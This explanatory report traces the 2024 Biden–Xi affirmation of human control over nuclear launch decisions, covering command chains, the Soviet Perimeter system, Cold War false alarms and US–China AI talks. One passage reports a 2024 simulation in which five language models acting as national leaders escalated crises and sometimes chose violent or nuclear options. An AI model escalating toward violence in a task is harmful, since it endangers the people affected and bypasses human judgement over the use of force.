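# The 2024 Biden–Xi affirmation of human control over nuclear launch decisions

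## What the leaders affirmed and how nuclear launches are decided

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House readout (a government's own published summary of a diplomatic meeting), both presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout contains a parallel sentence. The affirmation consists only of these two sentences, which this report calls the Lima statement. The leaders signed no treaty or joint text, and their governments provided no definitions or way to check compliance.

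On one reading, the statement shows that rivals may be able to deal with risks from artificial intelligence (AI) separately from the rest of their rivalry. The same White House readout records Biden's complaints about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, Chinese support for Russia's arms industry and Chinese military activity around Taiwan, yet the two presidents still agreed on a danger from AI. On a more skeptical reading, neither president wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war, so neither gave anything up, and their agreement tells us little about cases where one side would have to stop building something it wants.

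It is hard to judge between these without knowing what "the decision to use nuclear weapons" consists of, who takes part in it, and where a machine could replace a person.

### From warning to launch in the United States

The American system is the best documented. The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and may ask for advice but needs nobody's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this "sole authority" to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948.

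That one person relies on a very large apparatus called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It includes the people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. There are five steps from the first sign of an attack to a launch.

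The first is warning, and machines do nearly all of it. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine anywhere on Earth almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts detect the missile later. Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after its launch.

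People first become involved at the assessment stage, when duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. For North America, the assessment is based on sensor data and the judgement of NORAD's commander, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook. The teams look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. This takes time because the radar data arrives late, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might decide before it does. Some doubt remains even when both sources agree. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told her that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

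The third step is advice. Officers normally pass the alarm first to other advisers, then to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then to the president. If the attack looked massive and came as a surprise, the duty chief at the Pentagon centre or the head of Strategic Command would probably bring in the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would then go through the options. Other people have already done much of the choosing by this point, since planners worked out most of the options long before and lawyers checked them against the law of war. A military aide carries the options in a book inside a briefcase, the "football". Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, and it was later cut to a short list that a former aide compared to a breakfast menu. A president can ask for something that is not on the list,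 but in a crisis the planners would have time to put together only a small strike.

The president then decides alone. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If radars confirm a Russian attack ten minutes after launch, at most seventeen minutes remain before the president must decide, because the Pentagon needs about one minute to send an order and the land-based missiles need about two to fire. In that time, officials must also assess the attack, find the president, get him to a secure line and brief him, leaving some margin for things going wrong. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate he would have fewer than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Ronald Reagan remembered it as "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

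The president doesn't have to launch in those minutes. US submarines might well survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early, so he can wait and respond later. The pressure comes mainly from the missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy before they are launched. Congress was worried enough about this to request a study of ways to give the president more time. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, records several fears, including that the United States might launch on a false warning.

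Last comes execution. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which proves who he is and does nothing else. The Pentagon centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and launch crews compare the codes in it with codes from their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and the missiles go if two of the crews turn their keys. Three crews could refuse and it would make no difference. Land-based missiles can fire two minutes after the order arrives, submarines after about fifteen, and nobody can call a missile back. (Knight-Boyle takes several of these timings from a 2019 timeline by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer. They are outside estimates, so a minute either way shouldn't carry much weight.)

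Many people are involved in this chain, but few are in a position to judge whether a launch order should be carried out. A launch officer in a bunker can check that an order is genuine but has almost no way to tell whether it is lawful or sane. According to Knight-Boyle, only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command have both the information and the standing to question a president. They would have more room to do so if the president ordered a first strike with no attack incoming, which US policy does not exclude. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why the president was asking about nuclear weapons at all. The Lima statement also covers first strikes, since it concerns any decision to use nuclear weapons.

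### The Chinese chain of command

Much less is public about China. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. According to Chinese defence papers, the nuclear forces are directly under the commission. Outsiders do not know whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need the other members to agree, and China publishes nothing like the Pentagon's handbook.

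*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) describes a system whose main job has been to support the land-based missile force. It lists the automation of parts of the system, preparations for missile submarines, and early warning among the changes then under way. Early warning probably matters most for the Lima statement. China has long declared that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and a government that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating does not need to decide in ten minutes. Once it has sensors that detect missiles in flight, its leaders can launch before those missiles land, but they then have about as little time to decide as an American president. Under that time pressure, handing part of the work to a fast machine starts to look attractive.

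### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss human control usually ask whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. They often trace the terms to a Pentagon directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In fact the directive never mentions a loop. It defines kinds of weapon system, and other writers, among them Human Rights Watch (2013) and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, have matched the popular terms to its definitions:

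- A human is in the loop of what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only targets "that have been selected by a human operator".
- A human is on the loop of a human-supervised autonomous weapon. It picks and attacks targets by itself, but operators can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A human is out of the loop when the weapon, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" and nobody is supervising it.

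The directive deals with weapons selecting targets, whereas the nuclear question is whether to use the weapons at all, so its terms have to be adapted slightly. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* applies them to nuclear launches. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person chooses and authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone authorising the action or watching to stop it.

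Having a human in the loop is a weaker condition than it sounds. Under the directive, a person must select the targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and even time the shot. For weapons in general, the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders keep citing a stricter requirement that does not exist. The US insistence on a human decision for nuclear weapons is therefore a special rule, stricter than the one for other weapons.

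In a hypothetical case, infrared satellites detect what appear to be four missiles rising from the Pacific at 03:00. A computer compares the heat plumes with stored patterns and puts the chance of a real attack at 95 per cent. There are no missiles, and a software fault has caused the alert. Radar could show that the sky is empty, but not until 03:10.

With a human in the loop, the computer only displays its figure, and perhaps a suggested response. Officers then wake the president, who asks what the radars show. If he waits until 03:10, he hears that they show nothing and doesn't order a strike. But if he panics and orders one at 03:07, the war starts even though a human was in control throughout.

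With a human on the loop, the computer prepares the launch order and begins an eight-minute countdown, which the president or a senior officer can cancel. One of them may well do so, but that person has to be reachable and has to reject a figure of 95 per cent without data from a second sensor, because the countdown ends two minutes before the radars report. If the telephone line is down, the order goes out at 03:08.

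If no human has to approve the launch, the computer would send the order at 03:01 and the first missiles would leave their silos at 03:03. By 03:10, the empty sky would show that the warning was false, but it would be too late to stop the launch.

If nobody acts, a system with a human "in the loop" does not launch, while one with a human "on the loop" does. The second arrangement may be tolerable for some conventional weapons. The 2012 directive lets supervised systems defend bases and ships against sudden salvoes, and an operator who intervenes late can still halt the rest of the firing. But intervening after a nuclear launch cannot stop weapons already in the air.

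### What "AI" can mean here

The computer in that example could run anything from a simple fixed rule to a learned model. The fixed rule might be to send the launch order if the sensors report an attack and headquarters does not answer. An engineer writes the condition, anyone who reads it can tell what the machine will do, and 1960s electronics could run it. Many people wouldn't call this AI. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data. It might use sensor reports and intelligence to rank a president's options. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to rank them, so it is much harder to predict what it will rank first in a situation unlike those it trained on.

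*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme to link the command systems of all the services, including NC3 as one of its aims. The programme uses software of this second kind, with AI sorting and analysing incoming information for commanders. The paper also summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who gave five language models the role of national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear options in rare cases. Role-play with commercial chatbots is weak evidence about military software, but it does suggest that a ranking from a learned model can surprise the people who rely on it.

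The Lima sentence doesn't mention AI, although the White House placed it in a paragraph on that subject. Taken literally, it excludes both a crude rule and a sophisticated model from launching weapons by itself. It still allows either to advise a president who has eight minutes left to decide and may simply choose the first option listed.

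## Up to 2022: automated launch systems and the first promises of human control

The Soviet Union came close to building a crude automated launch system. In 1984 it tested Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand by Western writers, which was designed to launch its missiles after an attack had killed those who were supposed to give the order. Nobody has shown that another nuclear power built anything similar, although the Soviet Union's reasons for wanting such a system also applied elsewhere.

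### Why automate a launch

One reason for automated launch systems was fear of decapitation, a surprise strike that kills a country's leaders before they can order a reply. An arsenal does not deter an enemy that thinks it can cut the missiles off from their commanders. Soviet designers came up with Perimeter in the 1970s to deal with this threat, according to *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article that draws on interviews with Russians who designed and ran the system.

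Automation might also make a threat more believable. Retaliating after a country has been destroyed saves nobody, so an enemy might gamble that the surviving leaders would hold back. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless it was programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a leader who switches on an automated launch system gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. They tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against NATO countries that might come to Estonia's aid. All three studies gave some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than threats a human would carry out, though Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence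 somewhat inconsistent. Survey answers may also differ from how leaders would act in a real crisis.

Perimeter can't have been meant to make the Soviet threat more credible, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a more surprising explanation from an article in *Wired*. Two of the article's sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said that the system's purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who sees warning of an attack, and expects to lose his missiles if he waits, has a strong reason to fire at once. If he trusts a machine to retaliate after the bombs land, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This argument is better than it sounds at first, but it depends on him trusting the machine.

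Other governments had less alarming ways to prepare for the loss of their leaders. A missile submarine can stay hidden and fire later, and British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The United States gave some of its generals authority in advance, an arrangement called pre-delegation that existed in various versions from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair writes that commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Roughly the same conditions triggered Perimeter, but the Soviet system left much of the decision to equipment rather than to officers.

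Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, regardless of its effect on credibility, because it could raise the risk of nuclear use. They cite an opposing view from Lowther and McGiffin, who proposed an American Dead Hand in 2019.

### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter was inactive in normal times. According to Blair, the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, had to activate it by sending a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that normally prevented lower ranks from launching missiles on their own authority. The station could then act without headquarters.

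The system then needed evidence that nuclear weapons had gone off on Soviet territory and that the station had lost contact with the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz say it looked for the explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. As long as the station still had contact with the leaders, the decision stayed with them.

If both conditions held, the equipment assembled a launch order with unlock codes and sent it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Communications rockets there recorded the order and launched automatically. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they broadcast it to the missile fields below, and the nuclear missiles launched without any action by their crews.

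On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked a test of this sequence, which at first looked unremarkable. A communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and transmitted the launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew towards Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on the role of the people in the bunker. Blair writes of a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest ran automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a semi-autonomous system that transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, likewise describes a few military personnel deep underground who could launch the communications rockets once the conditions were met. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism,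 Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says that Perimeter could order a launch automatically or semi-automatically depending on its setting, which might explain why the other accounts conflict. The difference matters a great deal because a team that only carries out a procedure is hardly a human in the loop, unlike an official who is free to refuse.

The system's current status is also unclear. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to keep it on combat alert, but the National Security Archive says only that it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. Warrior Maven, a military news site, quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, as saying that Perimeter still functions and has been improved, though he did not explain how.

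Perimeter required ground tremors from explosions before it could launch, so a false alarm on a warning screen could not have set it off by itself. A machine that fired on warning alone would have lacked this protection, and the American and Soviet warning systems both produced convincing false alarms of attack.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

US command posts dealt with doubtful signals daily. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences between command posts from January 1979 through June 1980. The posts held another 147 to assess signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Four times they escalated to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never escalated to the top-level conference,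 which brings in the president.

One of those four cases came on 3 October 1979, when a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and registered it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

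Five weeks later, on 9 November, the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, because a test scenario had got into the live display. The memos in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), include Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They had their own lines to the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, along with ten fighters.

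In a less reassuring account later posted by the National Security Archive, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an attack was under way. If that account is right, Brown's memo was too favorable to NORAD. Brown also told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes. Wright repeats the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the actual cause is less certain. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

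A faulty 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending them messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the only response was to start a technical investigation.

The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June and lasted much longer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence. SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes SAC was sending bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines. Six minutes after the first signal the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and after twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles too. Shortly afterwards it showed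 220, all supposedly landed already. NORAD's screen stayed clear throughout because its data took a different route.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The officers still took 32 minutes to close the matter, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. On 6 June the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The bomber crews started their engines again, and SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

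The best-known story of the period comes from one of these nights. In Robert Gates's memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the numbers are close to those on SAC's screen that night.

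Hart and Goldwater thought the false alarms vindicated human judgement, because "the human part correctly evaluated" what the machines got wrong. Brown trusted the human safeguards too, but he told Carter that the situation was very serious and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. In its talking points on the alerts, his department accepted that a warning system had to be partly automatic, given how fast missiles fly, and that it would sometimes mislead. The political scientist Scott Sagan was more worried. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse.

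The officers got it right in large part because they had a second source of data. An engineer could have programmed a computer to do nothing unless the satellites and the radars agreed. Writing a rule in advance for a screen that shows 220 missiles already landed while the Pentagon is still standing would have been much harder. People can recognise nonsense that nobody has anticipated. But they also follow checklists, and on 6 June SAC followed its checklist and sent the crews back to their bombers, three days after everyone had learned that the screen was unreliable.

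### Petrov in 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. He had only minutes to judge the warning, because his superiors needed most of the half-hour flight time. He reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said that he had doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles and had not fully trusted the new satellite system.

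Petrov could only report to his superiors, who might have waited for radar confirmation or doubted the warning themselves. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore probably goes too far in crediting "a doubting overnight officer" with stopping a retaliatory launch. But the declassified US report it describes concluded that Soviet leaders at the time believed Washington was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first. They would have been ready to believe an alarm that Petrov passed on as genuine.

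### The promises of 2021 and 2022

The push for a public promise of human control came much later, with AI. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI, recommended that key states affirm a policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". As the Arms Control Association notes, the commission also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis.

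The word "authorize" covers only one step of a launch. If Blair is right about Perimeter, the Soviet generals in a sense authorized a launch when they sent the codes to the radio station, and the equipment carried out the remaining steps. A government with such a system could therefore sign the commission's sentence and comply with it.

In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to make the same promise. The word "political" seems to go further than ruling out control by machines, since it places control with the government rather than with the officer on duty.

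In August 2022 Britain, the United States and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed themselves to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" their own decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration made a similar commitment on 27 October in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, its main statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

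"Informing and executing" covers much more of the chain than "authorize" does, and more than the Lima sentence would two years later. "Executing" includes what happens after the order, so Perimeter would fail that test on Blair's account, because its missiles launched without their crews. "Informing" includes what happens before the president decides. In June 1980 a faulty chip sent three command posts false warnings of an attack, and according to Hart and Goldwater nobody at NORAD could see what the computer was sending them. On a strict reading, the 2022 wording forbids such an arrangement.

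It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon meant its promise to be read. The promise applies only to "critical" actions, a term the review doesn't define. Satellites and computers already did nearly all of the warning in 2022, so the Pentagon presumably thought it enough for officers to assess the results. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches that never mentions AI. In the same paragraph, the Pentagon denies that American land-based missiles are on "hair trigger" alert and says that the United States does not rely on launching them under attack. Wright had argued in 2015 that the option to launch quickly on warning was itself the danger, since a president could order a launch because of a false alarm. Keeping a human in the loop does not prevent a president from making that mistake.

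In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including China and Russia, jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the posture review calls Russia's nuclear rhetoric inconsistent with that statement. The review also reports "little progress" towards talks with China on reducing nuclear risks, despite consistent American efforts. By the end of 2022, only the United States, Britain and France among the five had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

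## 2023 to October 2024: Washington asks, Beijing declines

In 2023 and 2024 the US government urged other countries, above all China, to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, as it had done with Britain and France in 2022. China did not agree until November 2024, and it was not the only country with doubts. This reluctance suggests that the promise was not trivial to make.

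### The clause that Washington dropped

At a summit on military AI in The Hague on 16 February 2023, Bonnie Jenkins, a senior U.S. arms control official, presented the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). It set out non-binding norms for how armed forces should use AI, and Washington invited other states to endorse it. One clause repeated the 2022 promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

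The November 2023 version has no such clause. Jenkins explained the change on 13 November, as Breaking Defense reported in *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). She said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but that others thought the subject needed much more discussion, and that Washington removed it "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse".

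She did not name the governments that had objected. The Lawfare commentary *Too Much Too Soon* lists China among the cautious governments but says it is unclear who the others were or what bothered them. By mid-November, 45 countries, including Hungary, Libya and Turkey, had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration. China endorsed neither version, so the nuclear clause cannot have been the only reason it stayed out.

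Some objectors may have disliked that the clause covered more than the final decision. This is a guess, but Washington's public request to China the following year was narrower.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The Saturday before, the *South China Morning Post* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former State Department and White House official, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with the Chinese would be "low-hanging fruit", and that nuclear control was the obvious candidate because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, thought Beijing had signalled interest in discussing rules for AI.

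The word "ban" surprised experts because neither government had given any sign that it would accept a binding limit on its use of AI. A US ambassador told reporters beforehand that he did not expect any agreement on AI, and Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two sides might not be ready for a formal one.

Biden announced after the meeting that the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI, but he did not mention nuclear weapons. According to a *New York Times* report that Lawfare quotes, the two sides did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command. Instead, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official.

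Sullivan later wrote that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation", which would mean the effort began around the time of Woodside or a little earlier. He evidently remembered Wang's phrase, and Sullivan (2026) objects to it in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*: "With the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

Washington was also making no progress on proposals unrelated to AI. At a separate meeting on arms control that month, US officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and find ways to avoid incidents in space. Jenkins told the Senate in May 2024 that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined to meet again (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). Some of Beijing's reasons for hesitating over AI and nuclear weapons therefore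 probably applied to any American proposal for reducing nuclear risk.

### The Geneva talks

On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment, as Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*. Fox News quotes Dean describing it as a commitment that a decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being". His request was much narrower than the 2023 clause because his wording covered only the decision itself.

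Twelve days later, on 14 May, the two governments held their first official talks on AI. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that strict human control of nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear" (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

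According to the White House's list of participants, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces. Without anyone from the Central Military Commission, it seems unlikely that the Chinese delegation could have made commitments about how China's nuclear forces work.

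Each government then published its own summary. The US summary said American delegates had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but gave no details. The Chinese summary, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), said Beijing's delegates had called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and had taken a "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Beijing had complained before about US export controls on the advanced chips used for AI. Neither summary mentions nuclear weapons.

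People who were there have since described the day as a disappointment. Four of them told the *Los Angeles Times* for its May 2026 article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

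Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This account is slightly oversimplified, because the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, though a diplomat responsible for North America led it. Washington also made the mismatch worse by ruling out the subject that mattered most to the Chinese. The day before the talks, a US official told Reuters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

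### Did anyone in Geneva bring up nuclear weapons?

Sources conflict on how the Geneva talks dealt with AI in nuclear forces. Before the talks, a US official declined to "prejudge any specifics" when asked whether nuclear use would be a priority, Reuters reported. Afterwards, The Japan Times reported that officials from each side had stressed a shared desire to prevent nightmares such as "a computer-triggered nuclear war". In June, however, The Washington Times (2024) reported that during the talks Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces.

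The Washington Times was covering a 24 June event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, where Chhabra spoke. In the transcript, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), the journalist Ellen Nakashima asks him whether nuclear command and control came up in Geneva. He doesn't answer, but restates the American position that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision, and calls it widely agreed among US allies. Nakashima asks whether China agrees, and he replies, "Not agreed by China to date." When she later asks which AI risks China worries about "beyond nuclear command and control", he says he doesn't want to discuss private diplomatic talks.

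Chhabra confirmed that China had not agreed, but he never said that it had refused in Geneva. The newspaper may have had another source, but it doesn't mention one, and it seems to have read too much into his answer. The subject probably did come up in some form, since the meeting was only twelve days after Dean's appeal. The Japan Times also had details of the meeting, such as a broken coffee machine, that suggest it had talked to someone who was there. Its account is compatible with Chhabra's, because delegates can all say that they dread an accidental nuclear war without any of them having the authority to promise anything.

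The firmest evidence from the White House in mid-2024 is that Beijing had not agreed, so calling its position a "refusal" may overstate it. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was fairly hopeful at the same event. He said China would not discuss anything that might limit the growth of its arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear matters, and he thought both countries understood "on some level" the problems that AI raises for nuclear command.

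### July to October 2024

On 17 July, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions with the United States about a new round of talks on arms control and non-proliferation. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as part of China. China had already been declining a second meeting in May, so there was little to suspend.

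The announcement did not end the AI talks, which were on a separate track. In Beijing in late August, Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. That round did not take place while Biden was in office. Still, keeping AI out of the older arms control channel may have helped. Also in August, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that discussing AI in existing nuclear forums could tie it to governments' other disputes there. Its example was Russia, which had repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine.

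China's next chance to make the promise came in September, when Seoul hosted the second of the military AI summits that had begun in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", but China, which attended, did not. The blueprint included, in nearly the same words, the nuclear clause that Washington had cut from its own declaration.

The blueprint covered military AI in general, so a government that disliked any part of it had reason to stay away. China's decision to do so is therefore not clear evidence of another refusal to promise human control. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that governments had discussed AI in nuclear forces only as part of wider efforts on AI or on nuclear weapons. Before Lima, China had faced a public yes-or-no choice on the nuclear sentence alone only in Dean's appeal, which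 it could ignore.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. It explicitly prohibited using AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024). This made the 2022 promise somewhat firmer by turning it into an instruction to American agencies, although a later president could withdraw it. It did nothing to reassure Beijing about American motives. When Chhabra and his colleague Maher Bitar described the coming memorandum in June, Bitar said it was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and to get its security agencies to adopt the technology "responsibly, but also ambitiously".

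### Why China declined

Most of what outsiders know about China's reasons comes from American officials or from scholars outside the Chinese government. None of their explanations assumes that China wants computers to be able to launch its missiles. Zhao told the South China Morning Post (2024) just before the Geneva talks that China's policy community supported keeping humans in the loop, but that the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. If he is right, the leaders objected to making the promise but not to keeping humans in the loop.

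Distrust of American motives is the best-supported explanation. Sullivan, who made the remark about a trap, led the American side of the negotiation, and he also writes that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of US proposals to reduce risk. He has an interest in making his achievement look difficult, but China's own summary of Geneva supports him, because it includes a protest against American restrictions in what was supposed to be a discussion of safety. A Chinese official would have seen a country that was already withholding chips now proposing limits on what AI should do. Geopolitechs suggested at the time that China might be tying AI governance to the wider American pressure on its AI industry.

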